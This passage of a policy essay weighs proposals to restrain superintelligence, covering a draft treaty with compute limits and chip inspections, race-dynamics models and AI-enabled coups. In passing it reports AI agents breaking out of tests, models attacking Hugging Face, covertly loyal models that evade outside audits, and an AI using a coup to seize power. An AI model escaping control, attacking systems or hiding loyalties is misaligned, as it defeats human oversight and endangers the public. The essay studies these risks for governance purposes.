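So scientists saw this danger early, and governments have begun to act before mirror life exists. But nobody has had to give up much yet, because nobody can make mirror life. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* puts that 10 to 30 years away. Restraint will be tested if the last steps become cheap. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell, not a mirror one, that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. The Straits Times notes that scientists still disagree about how early in the work towards a mirror bacterium a ban should start, since the same techniques produce useful drugs.

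Some people are also suspicious of who is raising the alarm. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) notes that ordinary public funders in the United States, China and Europe paid for the early research, while philanthropies and networks worried about human extinction have been associated with the recent warnings. This doesn't make the warnings wrong, but it does mean that a fairly small circle has set the agenda so far, as at Asilomar.

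### Lists of technologies that people left alone

Several researchers have collected cases like these to find out how unusual restraint is. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes dozens in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Maas is compiling a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which he has not yet analysed.

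Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down over safety or ethics, including human cloning, nuclear energy and recombinant DNA. She suspects that economic forces are weaker than most people think. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. She also complains that people treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. Sotala and Yampolskiy's verdict on relinquishment comes close to doing this.

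Grace founded AI Impacts, a research group that has studied three cases in more detail. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* covers geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), nuclear power, and trials that infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine. It also lists about a dozen other plausible cases, such as airships and fracking, that the group has not investigated. The summary, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that. Climate scientists and activists nevertheless blocked even small experiments.

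All these researchers looked for cases of restraint. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes its method as brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing, and then picking a promising example. A few solid cases found this way are enough to show that restraint happens, but they can't show how often. Nobody has counted how many technologies have been both tempting and worrying. Maas's 160 cases would be half of them if there have been 320, but only 1% if there have been 16,000. The lists also can't show what causes restraint, because that would require comparing these cases with similar technologies that people did build.

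Maas points to a bias in the other direction. People remember the weapons that were built more than the ones that were abandoned, and they tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked. He is probably right, and this is a reason to think that the lists are too short, but it does not supply the missing comparison.

Some of the cases may not be examples of restraint. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century to drivers who found petrol engines more masculine and wanted to go touring, but the limits of early batteries were surely also a cause. He accepts that in some cases people thought a technology would not work or would cost too much. AI Impacts has a similar doubt about its own three cases. An earlier COVID vaccine would have saved many lives, but it is unclear whether Pfizer would have earned much more from it, so the company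 may have had little incentive to provide one sooner.

The lists also don't cover whether holding back was wise. The AI Impacts summary describes public support for today's nuclear safety rules as "gravely mistaken".

### Where AI differs

Commercial value makes restraint less likely in AI. Berg and colleagues wrote in 1975 that nobody had yet found a practical use for recombinant DNA, and the pressure to relax the rules grew along with the prospect of selling insulin. Nobody sells anything that depends on a mirror bacterium. AI companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year, and each step towards superintelligence gives them a better product to sell. Maas lists the absence of profitable intermediate steps among the factors that made past restraint easier. Grace counters that an AI that destroys its owners is worth nothing to them, so they have no real incentive to build one. That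 is true, but it only restrains the owners if they believe it, and they may expect to stop just short of building such an AI.

Fewer companies can train a frontier AI model today than there were laboratories able to splice genes in the late 1970s, which should make agreement easier. But the leading gene-splicing researchers signed the 1974 letter, while most of the people running the leading AI companies did not sign the open letter of March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause. Elon Musk signed it and announced his own AI company that July. The companies are also rivals backed by two governments, and no single funder can cut them all off as the NIH could with the laboratories.

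Restraint is sometimes possible even between rivals. Joe Carlsmith gives an example in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay he wrote in his own name while working at Anthropic. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if its rival gets there first, and only 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is going to rush, you do better to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing would raise your own risk from 10% to 50%, so you may well prefer to hold back too. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a credible promise can make a big difference. Biologists seem to have been in this position with mirror life. The argument fails if one side thinks the risk is close to zero, as President Trump appears to.

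Ease of detection is what most favours restraint in AI, at least while frontier training needs so many chips. By contrast, the Soviet Union showed that a biological weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant. Carlsmith thinks the dependence on chips gives governments a lot of leverage. AI Impacts is more doubtful, because a data centre training an AI may look the same from the outside as one updating a search engine. Inspectors would therefore need access to the chips themselves.

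The dangers of AI are harder to foresee than those of mirror life, which probably makes restraint less likely. Biologists could work out from known chemistry why a mirror bacterium might be deadly, and they largely agreed. Nobody can work out in the same way what the next AI model will do, and experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. But AI gives more warning as it develops. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises a study by the research organisation RAND, says that mirror life offers few reliable early signs and that the first successful experiment might already be too late. AI agents have already broken out of tests several times and done little lasting damage. AI Impacts found that people arguing against a technology still cite accidents such as Fukushima decades later, so these escapes may do more to encourage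 restraint in AI than any forecast has.

The column in Mint attributes the success of the mirror-life pause to five conditions, including a small research community and the absence of commercial money, and says that AI meets none of them. It adds that without all five, some scientists might still be trying to create mirror life. One case can't establish that all five conditions are necessary, and the 1974 pause held even though the biologists did not agree that the harm would be uncontainable, which is the first condition on the list.

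## The proposal to ban superintelligence by treaty

Campaigners have twice asked for an AI version of the biologists' pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). No leading developer stopped. In 2025 the institute called instead for a prohibition on superintelligence, and a group of researchers then drafted a treaty to enforce one.

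### One sentence and its signatories

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would therefore stay in place without public support, even if scientists thought superintelligence was safe.

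More than 71,000 people have signed the Statement, including 5,000 through a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, as well as Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. The text is short, which probably made it easier for people who agree on very little else to sign. It doesn't explain what counts as development, who would judge the consensus, or what to do about a country that ignores the ban.

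Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But a halt that lasts until certain conditions are met is a moratorium. Russell's main point seems to be that the burden of proof should fall on developers, who would have to show that superintelligence is safe before building it, as a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it.

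### What the polls asked

At about the same time, the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). 64% of respondents said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from this that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, since people can decline the fastest option without opposing a race.

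A campaign group ran this poll, so independent figures are useful. Roussel and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll as corroboration, but that poll dates from 2023 and measured something different, whether people thought AI threatened humanity's future (61% did). *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives better support. It reports a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

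Support for a ban depends on what it would ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported that 68% of likely voters in a Data for Progress poll supported temporarily pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence. Both results can be right if people want ordinary AI development to continue and never want superintelligence to be built. But a workable ban has to cover AI well below superintelligence, and the polls are much weaker evidence of how voters would feel about that.

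### The bills of September 2026

The Data for Progress question described a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled on 23 September. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass Congress. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill with the same aim that month. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes such efforts as a response to growing fears of AI systems escaping human control.

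Sanders and Casar's American bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence broadly enough to include any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that the best models of late 2026 already qualify. Casar clearly doesn't intend that. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* quotes him as promising that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", and the definition would need rewriting to keep that promise.

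The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. But the day before Sanders and Casar presented it, President Trump told the United Nations that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Hours after the bill was presented, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down and wanted global safety rules.

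### What a treaty would forbid

The most detailed plan for such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian nonprofit where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit the computing power that goes into training:

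- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer must hand over its code and data for inspection, use only approved techniques and get permission before it starts.
- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train what they like.

The ban would start at 10²⁴ training operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times that many. People could keep using models like this one, but could retrain them with no more than 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low partly because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and partly because methods improve, so the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year. Officials could allow exceptions for things like medical software and self-driving cars.

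An Executive Council would run the treaty. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. Inspectors from both countries would also have to give written approval for each training run in the middle band, wherever it took place. A French company training a fairly small model would therefore need American and Chinese permission. This arrangement reflects the two countries' lead in AI, but it would be hard to persuade France to accept it.

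The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving safety problems. Scher and colleagues acknowledge its drawbacks, which include forgoing useful AI and losing the American lead. They also admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet, and suggest starting with smaller steps.

### Counting the chips

Limits on training would be hard to enforce unless inspectors knew where the chips were. The treaty would therefore require every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a facility that the government has declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many.

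The number 16 is based on how long that many H100s would take to reach the treaty's thresholds. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. At half that speed, 16 of them do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second. They would need about a week to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban starts. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily, but training a forbidden model would be very slow. By comparison, the American chip rule of November 2026 lets a foreign data centre give Chinese companies about 47 times as much computing power without a licence.

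Verification would work roughly like this:

1. Within 120 days, each country finds its clusters and gives the treaty's technical body a list of them, with locations and serial numbers. Large data centres can stay where they are and keep their owners. Smaller clusters may have to move into declared facilities.
2. Inspectors track new chips from the factory to the data centre. A factory that they cannot monitor must stop making AI chips.
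3. Inspectors check what the chips are doing. They can install cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared work to see if they get the same result. They can also require slow connections between chips, because training has to move far more data between chips than running a finished model does.
4. If someone suspects a hidden site, the Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, and the country has to let inspectors in within 24 hours.

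Much of this resembles what nuclear inspectors already do, and the supply chain for AI chips is unusually easy to watch. Intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite hard to find. For those, the treaty relies on sales records, local police and whistleblowers, who would get protection and an offer of asylum abroad. These methods might work against a company, but they would be weaker against a government that wants to cheat, because it controls its own police.

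The challenge inspections have a more basic flaw, which is that the Executive Council has to approve each one by consensus. The United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence, could therefore each veto an inspection of its own sites. The Soviet Union had similar protection under the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft partly makes up for the veto by letting both powers run their own intelligence operations and forbidding interference with each other's satellites. A veto would also look very suspicious.

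### Why the treaty reaches into research

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but they think a limit on computing power would fail without them. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 H100 chips could train it in a week. Sudden advances would weaken the limit faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold.

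The treaty would therefore restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across many scattered clusters, and on faster AI chips. Countries could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research, but they could continue work on particular applications, such as drug discovery. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies together employ only about 5,000 technical staff. American courts might object, since they have never settled whether the government can impose secrecy on nuclear information discovered privately, let alone on mathematics.

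Interviews would catch a large programme more easily than they would catch three people with a new idea. They also work only if people do the research. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that running existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer, so the treaty could safely leave those models in use. If METR is right that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research, the draft is out of date on this point, and a treaty signed now would have to require monitoring of how people use their models as well as how they train them.

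### What happens to a state that refuses

Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members could own chips under supervision, which would give other countries a reason to join. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members would move on to sanctions and visa bans.

After that, the treaty allows "Protective Actions", which include hacking a project to sabotage it, seizing its chips and bombing its data centres. These actions must be proportionate, limited to stopping superintelligence and used only as a last resort. The attacking state must explain publicly what it attacked and what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate. A member may leave with twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large clusters, and it can still be attacked afterwards.

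Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think the threat works better when everyone understands it. Their precedents include the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither country had nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in Russia would be far more dangerous, and so would an American strike on China, which the text also permits. A treaty binds only its members, so a country outside it would be free to treat an attack as an act of war.

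### Why rivals cut corners

A treaty also needs two rival governments to both prefer stopping to racing. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave the classic reason to doubt that they would in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus care wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals its level of care.

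Suppose two teams know each other's capability, want only to win, and regard losing as no better than a disaster. If one leads by 0.2 in capability and chooses a level of care above 0.2, its rival can overtake it by choosing almost none. So the leader chooses 0.2, wins, and causes a disaster with a probability of 80%. If the teams are exactly level, disaster is certain.

In this model, more teams and more hostility can make things worse. Knowing how close rivals are also makes things worse, because teams that don't know this have less reason to cut their care to the minimum. This is a problem for people who want the United States and China to tell each other more about their AI projects, although it would not apply to information that proves a rival has stopped.

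The result depends heavily on how bad a disaster is assumed to be. In the example, a team loses no more by destroying the world than by coming second. Few governments would say that losing to a rival, even their worst enemy, is as bad as destroying the world.

### When a mutual pause pays

Roussel and colleagues change that assumption. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or to pause, and the result depends on five things:

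- the capability gap between the states, Δ;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0, if the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, if the winner takes everything;
- the cost of losing control, *C*, measured against the value of winning safely, which counts as 1;
- the uncertainty about who will win, σ;
- the level of safety, *s*, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

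A state that wins by racing therefore has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, which costs both states *C*. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, and acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. State *i*'s expected payoff against state *j* is

*P*(win) × [*sᵢ* − (1 − *sᵢ*)*C*] + *P*(lose) × [*sⱼ*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *sⱼ*)*C*].

Now suppose the two states are equal, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). If both pause, each wins safely half the time, so each expects 0.5. If one of them races while the other pauses, it gains a boost of 0.15/0.1 = 1.5, which raises its chance of winning from 50% to

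1 / (1 + e^−1.5) ≈ 0.818.

Its expected payoff is then 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). A mutual pause is stable if this is no better than 0.5:

0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) ≤ 0.5, which gives *C* ≥ 1.59.

So if both governments think a catastrophe is at least 1.59 times as bad as winning is good, neither gains by breaking a pause that the other keeps. Most people would put that ratio far higher for human extinction.

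A race can be stable too. If one state is already racing, the other's expected payoff is 0.425 − 0.15*C* if it races and about 0.182 − 0.123*C* if it pauses. Pausing alone is better only if *C* is above about 8.9.

Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds". Two equal states are in Preemption when the cost, *C*, is below 1.59, and both race even if they know it may end in ruin. Between 1.59 and 8.9 they are in Trust, where each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. Above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does. The fourth world, Subversion, requires one state to be clearly ahead. If that state would win an even contest 88% of the time and *C* is 2, it pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the other state races because that is its only real chance of winning.

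In Trust, good inspections could decide the outcome, since each side mainly needs to know that the other has stopped. This is the same situation as Carlsmith's example of two countries that would both go slowly if they could rely on each other.

### What the result depends on

The figure of 1.59 depends heavily on the assumptions. A winner's advantage of 0.7 lowers it to about 0.81, because losing is then less harmful. Doubling σ lowers it to about 0.76, because racing then raises the chance of winning by less. σ measures how much luck decides the race. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their equations somebody always wins.

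Beliefs about the risk matter far more. If a leader thinks racing carries a 1% risk instead of 15%, and still expects the same gain in speed, the cost needed for a stable pause rises from 1.59 to about 38. A president who calls the danger a hoax would put the risk even lower. In the model, a pause can serve a state's own interests, but only if its leaders believe the danger is real.

In the equations, a state that "pauses" against a racing rival still wins 18% of the time, and its win carries no risk. It behaves more like a very careful competitor than like a country that has stopped. If pausing instead means stopping and never winning, a mutual pause between equals becomes stable at *C* = 2.33 and is still worth 0.5 to each. But then no value of *C* is high enough to make stopping alone worthwhile, because the other state builds superintelligence anyway and imposes the same 15% risk on everyone.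 Safe Harmony disappears, and the case for a mutual pause depends entirely on trust or inspection.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see the danger as greater, and point to the British safety summit of 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. Much of their evidence is old, and since then Trump has rejected global control of AI and, in 2025, revoked President Biden's AI order. More recent evidence is stronger, such as the 2026 polls and the Chinese Communist Party's warning in *Qiushi* about an intelligence explosion. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement, but readers can check the paper's algebra themselves.

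### Threats instead of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a way to restrain superintelligence without an agreement. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that might give its owner overwhelming power, starting with spying and hacking and escalating to attacks on data centres if necessary. Because states would know this, none would attempt such a project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

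Deterrence by sabotage has the advantage that countries don't need to trust each other. But nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas a country has to sabotage a superintelligence project before it succeeds, so it must know how far along the project is. For this reason, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the arrangement would stay stable. It requires AI companies to have security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to spy on and sabotage their projects. Better security at OpenAI or Anthropic would make theft harder, but it would also weaken this kind of deterrence.

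Under this arrangement, Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control as moderate. States would also attack projects that threatened their power, even carefully run ones, and might leave alone a reckless project that seemed far behind. Still, sabotage needs no new institutions, so some version of it may happen even if no one adopts it as a policy. A treaty like MIRI's would keep the threat but add rules about when to use it and a way for a country to prove that it is complying.

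### Whether a government that can supervise AI can also forbid it

Supporters of a ban can tell people who would rather regulate that if governments can watch AI development closely enough to make it safe, they can probably also forbid it. They can add that building superintelligence isn't safe without that level of monitoring.

To make frontier training safe, officials have to find every large training run, judge whether it is dangerous, and stop it if it is. To ban such training, they only have to find and stop it, without judging the danger, which nobody knows how to do well. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that slowing or steering AI development takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it. He also co-wrote the MIRI treaty, so he is hardly neutral, but the American chip rule supports his claim, because a government could use the same checks on sellers and data centres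 to license training or to ban it.

But even if governments could enforce a ban, many voters want AI slowed rather than stopped, and so do the heads of some AI companies. This lack of support would also make a ban harder to enforce. Companies let inspectors in and report incidents partly because they expect to stay in business. Under a ban, some would hide their work or move abroad, and officials would need more power to get the same information. After the United States prohibited alcohol in 1920, states that had licensed saloons fairly well could not stop people drinking. Prohibition is a less discouraging precedent for AI as long as frontier training needs thousands of chips, since people can make alcohol at home.

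Supervision can also tolerate some failures that a ban can't. If licensed developers stay ahead, a small illegal project may do little harm, because its model will be weaker than the models used to defend against it. Under a ban nobody is ahead, so the first project to cheat successfully would have the most powerful AI in the world. This is a serious reply, but it holds only if the licensed models are safe and defending is not much harder than attacking.

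Another objection is that limiting use may take less power than preventing development. That is true of hospitals and banks, which regulators already inspect and which have a lot to lose. Barnett argues the opposite about very dangerous models. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models fill about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive, and a developer that deletes its model cannot prove that no copy survives. Use is therefore easier to control when users obey the law and the harm is local, but training is easier to control when a single hidden copy could be a disaster, which is what people who fear loss of control have in mind.

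The second half of the dilemma also has a gap, because it assumes that only government supervision could make superintelligence safe. Researchers might find a reliable way to build AI that does what people want, and developers might use it voluntarily. Barnett himself says that comprehensive monitoring is less useful to governments that accept lower safety and rely on lawsuits or company reports. That approach is reasonable only for people who think the risk is small or who trust every developer.

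The dilemma shows that two beliefs often held together can't both be true, that governments will reliably keep superintelligence projects safe and that they would be powerless to stop them. Governments able to keep these projects safe would have most of the means to ban them, so someone who trusts governments to keep them safe has to explain the lack of a ban by what governments want. The dilemma doesn't prove that a ban would work.

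### How governments could lose the ability to stop

Those means may not last. Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to undo:

| How hard to undo | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Developers fool the systems that monitor chips; AI companies gain too much political influence; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules |
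| Difficult | Existing chips spread too widely to track; too many places make new ones; people learn to train models across scattered clusters; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; world politics shifts against a deal |
| Almost impossible | Better methods cut the computing power that training needs; a new kind of AI needs far less of it; someone builds a catastrophically dangerous model, publishes one, or releases one that can survive by itself |

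Many of these problems make the others worse. For example, untracked chips matter more if training needs fewer of them. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the fastest rate, the training needed to reach the same ability would fall from 10²⁴ operations to 10²² in less than 14 months, instead of the four years in the treaty's cautious case.

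Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can do enough AI research to produce a directly dangerous successor. By that definition, the companies that are handing their research to AI may build a catastrophically dangerous model before anyone builds a superintelligence. He thinks governments would then have to monitor how people run models, even on fairly small clusters, and might be unable to.

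But the chip rule that the US wrote to hold China back also gives officials a better idea of who uses large clusters abroad. Barnett recommends more measures like this, including chips that report their location and renting out computing power instead of selling chips to small buyers. He also wants companies to report dangerous capabilities and incidents, and the US and Chinese governments to begin sharing information, but none of these steps would stop any training now.

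He admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. That is good advice for a measure like a chip register, which a government can drop with little loss if the danger turns out to be small. It is less clearly right for the halt itself, because stopping ten years too soon would mean ten years without whatever medicines and other benefits better AI would have brought.

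## The danger that those who control AI answer to no one

A government strong enough to supervise or ban frontier AI could also abuse that power. A company that builds the strongest models with little supervision could abuse its power too. In both cases, the AI may do what the people who control it want, and the danger is that nobody can overrule or remove them.

### Orders that people can refuse

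Rulers have always needed other people to collect taxes, guard prisons and fire on crowds, and any of these people may refuse. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin with the help of rebel soldiers, but civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money and workers went on strike. He gave up within five days. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, and lawmakers voted the decree down within hours.

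Owners depend on their staff too. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Chesterman (2026), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, treats this as a victory of money over the company's charitable mission, but the episode also shows how much the company needed its researchers.

Elections, courts and boards all depend on people being willing to refuse a leader's orders. A ruling against a president changes nothing unless officials and soldiers obey the court instead of him. If AI could do their work and always obeyed him, he could ignore judges, voters and strikers. People have often carried out terrible orders, so this check is unreliable, but anyone planning a coup has had to consider that people might refuse.

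Oil states offer some indirect evidence, since a government funded by oil needs less from its citizens. Michael Ross compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no sign that oil had made them more authoritarian. Rulers who need people less may plausibly listen to them less, but the historical evidence is inconclusive.

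### How a few people could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways very capable AI could let one person or a small group take over even an established democracy.

The simplest way for a leader to escape accountability is to replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. A president might hand the work of soldiers, police and civil servants to AI one department at a time, each time with a good argument about cost. If every system takes its orders from him, he ends up with a state that cannot refuse him. Developers can influence whose wishes a model considers, sometimes without meaning to. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions, and xAI changed the model's instructions.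 But no state has replaced its army or ministries with AI, so the takeover described here is a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption partly applies, because armies and ministries change their procedures slowly. Legislators would also see much of the change coming.

Secret loyalties would be harder to detect. Someone at a developer could train a model to serve one person covertly while behaving normally for everybody else. If the army and several ministries then bought the model, the loyalty would spread with it, and a model that helped build its successors might pass the loyalty on. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that researchers have built test models with limited secret loyalties, which audits from the outside can miss. A coup would require a much more flexible loyalty, and people can so far only reason about whether anyone could train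 one without colleagues noticing.

A few people might also have strong AI when nobody else does. They could put hundreds of thousands of copies to work on hacking, weapons design, propaganda and political strategy while regulators and rivals had only older models. Exclusive access already happens, so this part of the argument has the best evidence. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was available only to OpenAI's staff. How much power exclusive access gives is less certain. A lead of a few months is probably not enough to overthrow a state, but it would matter far more if AI sped up research so much that the lead became an enormous difference in ability.

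Anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report *AI-enabled coups* argues that a coup attempt would make it much easier for an AI with its own aims to take power, because the plotters could not easily use people to control it. If that is right, people who fear coups and people who fear losing control of AI have more in common than they usually think.

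### Companies and states

A state already has an army, prisons and legal authority over everyone in its territory, and it can prosecute a company's chief executive. A company has no such powers, but voters have no say over who runs OpenAI or Anthropic, whereas they can remove a democratic government.

Companies also have most of the technical knowledge. Chesterman thinks the most important division in AI may be between public and private power, not between the West and China. He notes that the research behind today's models began in publicly funded universities, but by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked by Stanford's AI Index. A government that cannot build or test such models itself has to rely on what the companies tell it.

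Chesterman compares technology companies to the East India Company, which had its own army. After the Indian Rebellion of 1857, Britain transferred the company's territories and troops to the Crown and put them under a minister who answered to Parliament. He thinks states might one day nationalise AI companies similarly, though he sees no appetite for it now. The precedent isn't very comforting, because Indians had no vote for that Parliament, so their new ruler was no more accountable to them than the company had been. Chesterman also observes that only China has succeeded in breaking up its big technology companies, and its government does not answer to voters.

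Putting AI under government control can remove a check on the government. Anthropic insisted on contract terms that limited the Pentagon's use of its models for mass domestic surveillance, which a nationalised Anthropic could hardly have done. Governments can also restrain companies. Private and public control are probably both most dangerous when a president and the heads of the leading companies want the same thing, because neither side then has a reason to stop the other.

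Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* goes further and argues that no existing institution could develop such an AI without inviting attack, because the system would threaten everyone if it were out of control and would still threaten every adversary of whoever had it if it were under control. This argument counts against trusting either states or companies with superintelligence, but, like deterrence by sabotage, it assumes that rivals would notice the project in time.

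### Models used behind closed doors

People cannot object to a use of AI they have never heard of. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the companies developing the most advanced systems will use them internally first, and may increasingly hold back products to gain an advantage over competitors.

The model a company uses internally can also be quite different from the one its customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that companies train the public version to refuse harmful requests and limit what it can access, while their own researchers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Employees with the right permissions therefore have the best opportunity to misuse a model and are the least likely to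 be refused.

Kwon and Casper compared how the EU's rules, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law dealt with companies' internal use of AI as of January 2026. They found three recurring gaps. First, it is often unclear when the rules apply. SB 53 and RAISE, for example, explicitly mention internal use but don't define key terms such as "extensively". Second, the rules rely on occasional assessments, although companies can change an internal system continuously. Third, officials cannot independently find out which systems exist. California and New York require summaries of the risks but not the underlying test data, while the EU requires a detailed report only when a company puts a model on the market. The federal bill would let officials demand a model's code and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

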